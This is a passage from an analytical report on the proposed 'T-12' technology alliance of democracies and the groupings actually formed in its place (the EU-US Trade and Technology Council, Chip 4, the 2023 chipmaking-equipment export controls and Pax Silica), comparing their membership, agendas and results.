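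The bill had prominent supporters. In *Bipartisan Senators Introduce Legislation to Reassert Democratic Leadership in Technology Strategy* (2021), Warner's office published endorsements from Madeleine Albright, a Democratic former secretary of state, and Stephen Hadley, a Republican former national security adviser. On 30 March ten security and foreign policy figures, most of them former senior officials, wrote in support to Blinken and Sullivan, who had no vote in the Senate but would have to make such a partnership work. The signatories included Fontaine and the former defence secretary Ash Carter.

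The Senate referred the bill, S.604, to its Foreign Relations Committee. The bill's sponsors included Bob Menendez, the committee's chairman, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Even so, the bill never became law.

### Why no single alliance followed

By October 2021 Ignatius was impatient. He wrote in the Post that the administration was pursuing a big idea through a series of small ones. In September the TTC had met in Pittsburgh and the leaders of the Quad had met in Washington. More than 30 countries had just issued a joint statement on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

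Officials had considered launching a broader technology initiative in early October at a ministerial meeting of the OECD in Paris, but French anger over a submarine contract helped to stop it. In September Australia had cancelled an order for French submarines and turned to the United States and Britain. All four countries were on Cohen and Fontaine's list. About a week after the cancellation, a piece in Le Grand Continent (2021) recommended the T-12 partly because its members had a "deep track record of trust and collaboration".

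The episode is also awkward for the proposal because the administration chose the OECD, which Cohen and Fontaine had ruled out, as the setting for a broad initiative.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Officials told Ignatius that small announcements attracted less hostility at home from opponents of globalisation. Keeping the efforts separate also avoided the appearance of an alliance against China, which might scare off India and some Europeans. The Quad's statements after its September summit support this explanation, since they did not mention China. Cohen and Fontaine, by contrast, had publicly announced their group's purpose while counting on India as a founding member.

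Ignatius also blames American politics. Democrats did not want to rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement, and Biden had kept using tariffs. A $52 billion plan to support American chipmaking had passed the Senate in June but stalled in the House. Allies complained that Washington did not consult them enough. The United States was asking for cooperation on technology while offering little new access to its market.

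These explanations come from Ignatius, a columnist who wanted the alliance and relied partly on unnamed officials. He does not report that anyone in the administration studied the T-12 and rejected it. It is more likely that officials agreed with its purpose but divided the work among groups that already existed or were easier to start, and that nobody in government argued for a single group of twelve.

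### The argument from a shared internet

Graham Webster of Stanford University and Justin Sherman, who had surveyed the democracies' positions on Huawei for the Atlantic Council, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (Foreign Affairs, 2021), they pointed out that the Quad governments had once promoted a "global" internet but left the word out of their technology principles of September 2021. They took this as a sign that democracies were giving up on a connected world and forming clubs, each relying on its own trusted suppliers.

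They oppose this for practical reasons. Splitting the infrastructure would mean duplicating very complex supply chains at great cost, if anyone could do it at all. Cyberattacks would still cross the divide. Rivals that depend less on each other also have less reason to avoid crippling each other's critical infrastructure. Webster and Sherman suspect that gatherings of democracies might be "diplomatic busywork" because the democracies disagree so much.

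How far this applies to the T-12 depends on the version. Cohen and Fontaine wanted to audit supply chains, restrict some exports and finance alternatives to Huawei, and most of that is compatible with a connected network. They did not propose a separate internet. The point applies more to the memo, which actively favored some separation and, through the trust zones, would have made it a condition of membership.

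Interdependence also carries a risk that Webster and Sherman pass over quickly. The findings in S.604 include several cases in which the Chinese government used other countries' dependence on trade against them. It cut off tourism to South Korea, put large tariffs on Australian barley and blocked exports to Japan of rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. Trade may well discourage an attack on a power station, but it did not discourage these measures. These cases support reducing particular dependencies, which Webster and Sherman could accept, since they too want governments to single out narrow areas for special scrutiny and stay open elsewhere.

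Nick Clegg, writing as Meta's president of global affairs, shared Webster and Sherman's fear that the internet was breaking into national and regional pieces, but he wanted the techno-democracies to work together against the authoritarian model. Although Meta has an obvious commercial interest in keeping foreign markets open to its platforms, the disagreement is real. Clegg sees cooperation among democracies as a way to protect the open internet, while Webster and Sherman worry that a club formed to defend it will end up closing off part of it.

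### The democracies' own record

The name "techno-democracies" implies that democracies use technology better than autocracies do. Maya Wang, Frederike Kaltheuner and Deborah Brown disputed this in *Where Are the Techno-Democracies?* (2022), published in the journal Democracy. They think China's mass surveillance may be unprecedented in modern history, but they object to how the US government described the contest.

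In their view, talk of values hid ordinary protectionism. The Trump administration attacked TikTok as a threat to privacy, yet data brokers sold sensitive information on nearly everyone in the United States because Congress had never passed a general privacy law. Democracies had also helped build the Chinese system of censorship and surveillance they now condemned. North American companies reportedly helped design the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and American firms still supplied components and know-how for Chinese surveillance. The Trump administration's Clean Network initiative nevertheless listed some of these companies as "clean". The United States had spied on its allies, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel, and police in American cities were increasingly using facial recognition.

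Finally, they argue that democratic values built into a product cannot replace courts, laws and oversight. A camera made in Sweden may do as much harm as one made in Shenzhen if nobody limits how the police use it.

Cohen and Fontaine saw some of these problems. They raise the spyware sales of Israel's NSO Group, but as something for members to discuss after joining. Israel would be a member from the start, and nothing in the article would make a member change its own practices before setting rules for others. S.604 goes a little further by including privacy among the criteria and ordering the State Department to assess how other countries, but not the United States, protect privacy and human rights.

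Critics disagree over whether reform at home should come first. In *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (2021), Human Rights Watch says the United States can offer an alternative "only if it first gets its own house in order". That condition would have postponed any group for years, because Congress had long failed to agree on a privacy law. Wang and colleagues also ask for a privacy law and surveillance reform, but they want Washington to work with like-minded governments on export controls and on human rights in technical standards as well, which are two of the T-12's main tasks. Their criticism is therefore more useful as a demand on the members than as a case against having a group.

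### Interests or regime type

Another objection is that requiring members to be democracies excludes countries whose help matters. Ignatius reports that some people welcomed Biden's plan for a bland virtual summit because a bolder gathering might leave out "valuable partners that are deficient on the democracy ledger". On this view, the United States should choose partners by what they can contribute and what they want, whatever their form of government.

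Whether to limit the group to democracies hardly matters for chipmaking equipment, because the three governments that matter are all democratic. It matters more for digital trade. In June 2020 Singapore signed an agreement with Chile and New Zealand that included ethical standards for AI. Cohen and Fontaine list neither Singapore nor New Zealand, even as later members, although both had already done some of the work that the T-12 would have started.

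The case for keeping the democratic test is strongest on surveillance. A rule against using facial recognition for mass intimidation is worth little if some of the governments that write it intimidate their own citizens. A third possibility is to judge governments by their conduct. By 2024 Blinken was speaking of "digital solidarity." In reply, *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024), a paper from the think tank New America, called for a focus on values "rather than actors" and for openness to China on standards for new technology. Applied to facial recognition, this approach would produce a rule that any government could adopt and that would also bind American police.

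### The article's answers

Cohen and Fontaine anticipated several objections, though not the one about the democracies' own record. One was that the world already has enough international bodies. They replied that none of these brought the advanced democracies together on technology. That was true in October 2020, but a year later the TTC and the Quad were doing part of that work, and a new group would have had to show what it could add.

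Cohen and Fontaine concede that China and Russia would probably treat the T-12 as a threat, but they judge that failing to cooperate would do far more harm. They point to the pandemic, when democracies failed to coordinate travel rules or aid to poorer countries and China benefited. The example shows that disunity is harmful, but it has little bearing on how China would respond to joint export controls, which aim to hold it back. Ignatius, who supported the plan, thought China's response was the main danger, because attempts to deny a country markets and raw materials have sometimes led to conflict.

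A Chinese think tank soon circulated a paper called "Competition without Catastrophe", which proposed dialogue and new forms of cooperation on cybersecurity. Biden's officials saw it as part of a charm offensive by a worried government. They may have been right, but talks would also have given China's rivals a chance to find out what it would agree to. Cohen and Fontaine had left some room for such talks, on climate technology and AI safety.

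Cohen and Fontaine's weakest answer is to the realist, who doubts that such a group could succeed. They agree that cooperation is hard and that democracies are less alike than people suppose, and they take this as a reason to experiment. But that reason does not favour a group of twelve with a dozen technologies on its agenda over a smaller trial with less at stake.

They then compare the moment to 1944, when the Allies met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire to design the postwar monetary system. In one respect, the comparison weakens their case for a group of democracies, because the Soviet Union sent a delegation and the Allies shared a war rather than a form of government.

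### What Cohen and Fontaine argued next

Six months after the article, Cohen and Fontaine published *The Case for Microlateralism* (2021), another essay on international cooperation, in Foreign Affairs on 29 April. "Microlateralism" is their word for efforts that a small country leads and larger ones join. They mention the T-12 once, in a list of proposed groupings that also includes the D-10 and an enlarged Quad, and do not say that it was their own proposal.

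The essay does not withdraw the earlier proposal, but it recommends a different approach, favouring efforts with "clearly defined, time-bound goals" over "broad mandates of indefinite duration". The T-12, with its four functions and an agenda that was meant to grow, has the second kind of mandate. Feldstein had made much the same complaint about its scope.

Cohen and Fontaine also accept leadership by countries that are not democracies. Their examples of success include Qatar, which brokered an agreement between Lebanese factions in 2008, and Jordan, which brings larger states together on counterterrorism. They suggest that Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates might lead the next stage of the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states. They evidently see democracy as a requirement for some tasks but not others, which is a more flexible position than the one in the T-12 article.

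On technology, Cohen and Fontaine proposed starting with digital government. Estonia had built X-Road, an open-source system that other countries, including Finland and Japan, were using to improve their own services. Cohen and Fontaine wanted Estonia to lead a forum on the subject, though it was not among the twelve countries they had chosen for the T-12 or the eight they hoped to add.

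## The groupings that were built: the TTC, Chip 4 and Pax Silica

### The Trade and Technology Council

The Biden administration preferred several separate initiatives to one alliance, and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) had the widest agenda of them. The European Commission proposed it on 2 December 2020, in a plan for relations with the incoming administration, and the two sides launched it at a summit in Brussels in June 2021. Its only members were the United States and the EU, so Japan, South Korea and Britain had no seat. France, Germany, Finland and Sweden took part through the EU, an arrangement that Cohen and Fontaine had rejected as too complex. The design was closer to Feldstein's advice to repair the transatlantic relationship before starting anything larger.

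Blinken chaired the council with the US commerce secretary, the US trade representative and two executive vice-presidents of the Commission. Officials did most of the work in ten working groups, whose subjects included technical standards, supply chains, export controls, investment screening and the misuse of technology. Ministers met six times, first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and last in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

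In Pittsburgh, the ministers began their work on AI by criticising authoritarian governments that were testing "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour. In December 2022 they published a joint roadmap on how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and in May 2023 a list of 65 AI terms with agreed definitions. Neither document required anyone to test AI systems, but the shared definitions had some practical use. The EU was writing a binding law on AI while the United States relied on voluntary guidance, and a company selling in both markets would otherwise have to satisfy two meanings of the same word.

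The work on chips was more concrete. The two sides agreed to warn each other of disruptions to semiconductor supply and to share information about subsidies, to avoid outbidding each other for the same factories. They used the warning system to follow the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, after China restricted their export in 2023. Cohen and Fontaine had wanted the T-12 to start with this kind of exchange.

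The council achieved the most on export controls, though against Russia rather than China. Its working group had already brought together the responsible American and European officials when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the two sides quickly adopted closely matching restrictions on chips and other technology. The council's contribution is hard to judge. Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea imposed similar controls without being members, so shared alarm at the invasion probably mattered more.

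The hardest transatlantic disputes were handled outside the council. Separate negotiators dealt with American steel tariffs and the transfer of Europeans' personal data to the United States, and a special task force dealt with the American subsidies for electric cars that angered European governments in 2022. Each side also kept full control of its own regulation, so the council could discuss the EU's rules for large platforms but could not settle the dispute over them. These arrangements kept the meetings friendly but limited what they could achieve.

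The council did not hold a seventh meeting before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it seems to have been dormant since. The US and the EU have dealt with technology in trade negotiations instead. In a joint statement on tariffs in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

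The Commission published its proposal seven weeks after the T-12 article, which leaves room for influence, but there is no known evidence of any.

### Chip 4

In March 2022 the United States proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The press called it Chip 4 or Fab 4, and its formal name was the US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group. The grouping made sense because American companies lead in chip design, Taiwanese companies in manufacturing for other firms, South Korean companies in memory, and Japanese companies in many of the materials. Taiwan was included from the start, whereas the T-12 would have added it later. The other three governments have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so they could do little more than hold an online meeting of officials under an inconspicuous name.

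The South Korean government hesitated for months. China, including Hong Kong, bought about 60 percent of the country's chip exports, and both big South Korean memory makers had large factories there, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi. Chinese officials and state media warned Seoul against joining. The government took part in a preliminary meeting in September 2022 but insisted that the group did not aim to exclude any country. The following month the United States announced sweeping controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and gave the two Korean companies a one-year exemption for their factories there. The American and South Korean governments settled this directly, though a chip group might have been expected to handle such a problem.

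Senior officials of the four held their first meeting by video on 16 February 2023. They discussed an early warning system for chip shortages and reportedly did not discuss export controls. This appears to be the group's last publicly reported meeting, and the group has produced no known agreement or project. Its work covered only one item on the T-12's opening agenda, the security of semiconductor supply chains, and there is no sign that Chip 4 came from the article. It more closely matches Campbell's wish, reported in early 2021, to work with a few key partners in Asia.

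### The equipment controls of 2023

By the time of that call, the countries that make chipmaking equipment had already reached an arrangement outside Chip 4. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and agreed to bring Dutch and Japanese export controls closer to those the United States had introduced the previous October. They published no text, and for weeks the governments would hardly confirm that an agreement existed.

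Each country then acted under its own law. On 8 March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the Netherlands would require export licences for some lithography machines on grounds of national security. The letter named neither China nor ASML. On 31 March the Japanese economy ministry announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, cleaning, deposition and etching. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September.

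The gap between agreement and enforcement gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, although ASML said it was largely filling older orders. The American and Dutch rules also differed. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over shipments to advanced Chinese fabs of two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, which suggests that American pressure continued after the agreement.

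Still, this was the only one of these efforts to carry out the most important item on the T-12's later agenda. It had no secretariat and no public meetings, and one of its three members was the Netherlands, which Cohen and Fontaine had left for later. Its plan is much closer to the one Khan and Flynn published six months before the article than to the T-12. Saif Khan later joined the staff of Biden's National Security Council, which makes his work a more plausible source than the T-12 but does not prove a connection.

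### Pax Silica

The Trump administration built the grouping whose membership most resembles the T-12's. The State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. All except Singapore were on Cohen and Fontaine's list. The Netherlands took part without signing.

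The group then grew faster than the T-12 would have. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026, and India followed on 20 February. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described India's entry as another sign that India and the United States were resetting relations after a turbulent year. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined in the spring. At a second summit in June, Helberg announced that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported. Italy signed at the end of July.

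Ten of the twelve T-12 countries have signed the Pax Silica declaration: Australia, Finland, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. That number has not changed since June. Canada attended the launch as a guest but has not signed. France has not signed for itself, but the European Commission signed "on behalf of the EU", according to its notice *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Commission's signature has little effect on French export licensing, which remains a national decision.

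Of the eight countries that Cohen and Fontaine hoped to add within five years, Chile, Italy and the Netherlands have joined Pax Silica, and Taiwan takes part without being a signatory. Brazil and the three African countries are absent. ITIF counts 25 signatories in all by August 2026, while Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

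### What members must bring

Countries do not have to be democracies to join Pax Silica. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention democracy or human rights. It refers to "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests" and to reliable suppliers committed to fair market practices. A country therefore qualifies by contributing something to the supply chain. Qatar and the UAE, both monarchies, offer large state investment funds and cheap energy for data centres. Kazakhstan and the Philippines have minerals, and Panama has the canal.

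Pax Silica has no democratic test, so it gives the United States partners that the T-12 would have excluded. The lack of a test would matter most for rules on surveillance, but Pax Silica has not written any. Its declaration does not cover facial recognition, which was the T-12's test case, or cyber deterrence or digital currency.

Pax Silica covers mostly the economic part of the T-12's agenda. In its declaration, members say they will cooperate on investment security, build trusted data centres and fibre-optic cables, and reduce excessive dependencies. On technology protection, they stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own export controls and promises only to help enforce the others'. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all belong, but the declaration does not commit them to a common list of controlled equipment. Some people in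 India had expected a "club" that would control the choke points in chipmaking. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) answered that the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors.

The United States runs the group through the State Department, which convenes the meetings and makes separate agreements with individual members. Bean calls this a "hub-and-spoke" model and considers it flexible, because Washington can ask each partner for what it does best. Cohen and Fontaine wanted allies to feel like partners, but bilateral deals make that harder because the government at the centre knows and decides more than the rest.

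### The two later declarations

At the June summit, 35 countries, more than belonged to Pax Silica, signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI, and they plan to cooperate on energy, data centres and the joint export of AI technology. The statement does not oppose strict rules and calls for AI to be "secure and trusted", so it is milder than the commitment to growth over strict regulation described in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). But it does not mention testing AI systems for danger or investigating their safety. The TTC's roadmap was at least an attempt to agree on how to measure risk, and even the T-12 article listed AI safety among the subjects members should study.

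In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In one respect this resembles the article's limited opening to rivals, though it is outside the group.

On 15 November 2026 ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting technology. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. These would bring Pax Silica closer to the structure Cohen and Fontaine described,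 in which officials continue the work between summits.

The signatories also agreed on which "sensitive technologies" they want to protect. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), these include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Governments have to agree on what needs a licence before they can adopt common export controls, but the declaration itself creates no trade bans or treaty obligations.

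No EU country was among the ten signatories, so the technology security group may start without the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-written news item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, but there is no confirmation that they did.

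The declaration does not name China, but Chinese officials took it as directed at them. A foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed circles drawn along ideological lines, though that description fits poorly with a group that includes Qatar and Kazakhstan. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argued, more practically, that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the members' companies of a market. South Korea had similar worries about Chip 4.

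### Results so far

Pax Silica has many signatures but few finished projects. Bean, writing after the June summit, found "few tangible outcomes to date". He reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent for leaving out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind, and wanted to see investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or construction by its first anniversary in December 2026.

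Funding is the obvious shortfall. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, a twentieth of what S.604 would have authorised in 2021. It also hoped to attract private and state investors, and Bean names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala as proposed contributors. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the American money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

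The most specific project is a "Silicon Highway" for cargo, beginning in Panama. Shippers would attach cryptographic records to their goods, AI software would assess each shipment's risk, and qualifying cargo would clear customs faster. Bean points out that the same data could help enforce export controls on AI chips, which smugglers can otherwise route through third countries. The State Department offered up to $50 million and took applications for eight days in August. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify that anyone had won the award or started work.

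The United States and the Philippines plan to build an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, north of Manila. Farmers' organisations fear that farmers will lose their land to it. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the agency in charge of the site, said in May that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Opposition has continued, and Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting as the ten governments signed in San Francisco. Cohen and Fontaine, who paid much attention to whether governments would cooperate, gave very little to whether people living beside the new factories would accept them.

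Pax Silica resembles the T-12 partly because any American official who listed friendly countries with strong technology sectors would arrive at many of the same names. There is no known evidence that Helberg drew on the article. Krach, who held Helberg's current State Department post, proposed his own group of ten to twelve technology democracies in 2020, so the department had a similar idea of its own to build on.

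### The groups compared

| Group | Who belongs | How it is run | T-12 tasks taken up | What it produced | Link to the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-12 (proposed 2020) | Twelve techno-democracies, growing to about 20 | Informal meetings and working groups, without a heavy secretariat | Information, standards, investment and policy, then export controls | Nothing, as no government founded it | The proposal itself |
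| TTC (2021) | The United States and the EU | Ministers and ten working groups; apparently dormant since January 2025 | AI standards, supply chains, export controls, investment screening | AI roadmap and glossary, chip warning system, help in aligning controls on Russia | Likeness only; the European Commission proposed it |
| Chip 4 (2022) | The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Online meetings of officials; none reported since February 2023 | Security of chip supply | Talks on early warning | Likeness only |
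| Equipment arrangement (2023) | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands | Unpublished agreement, with separate national rules | Controls on chipmaking equipment | Dutch and Japanese licence requirements | Likeness only; closer to Khan and Flynn |
| Pax Silica (2025) | About 25 signatories, including ten of the T-12 countries | State Department summits and bilateral agreements; five working groups proposed | Supply chains, investment, trusted networks, some technology protection | Three non-binding declarations, a planned fund and early projects | Likeness only |
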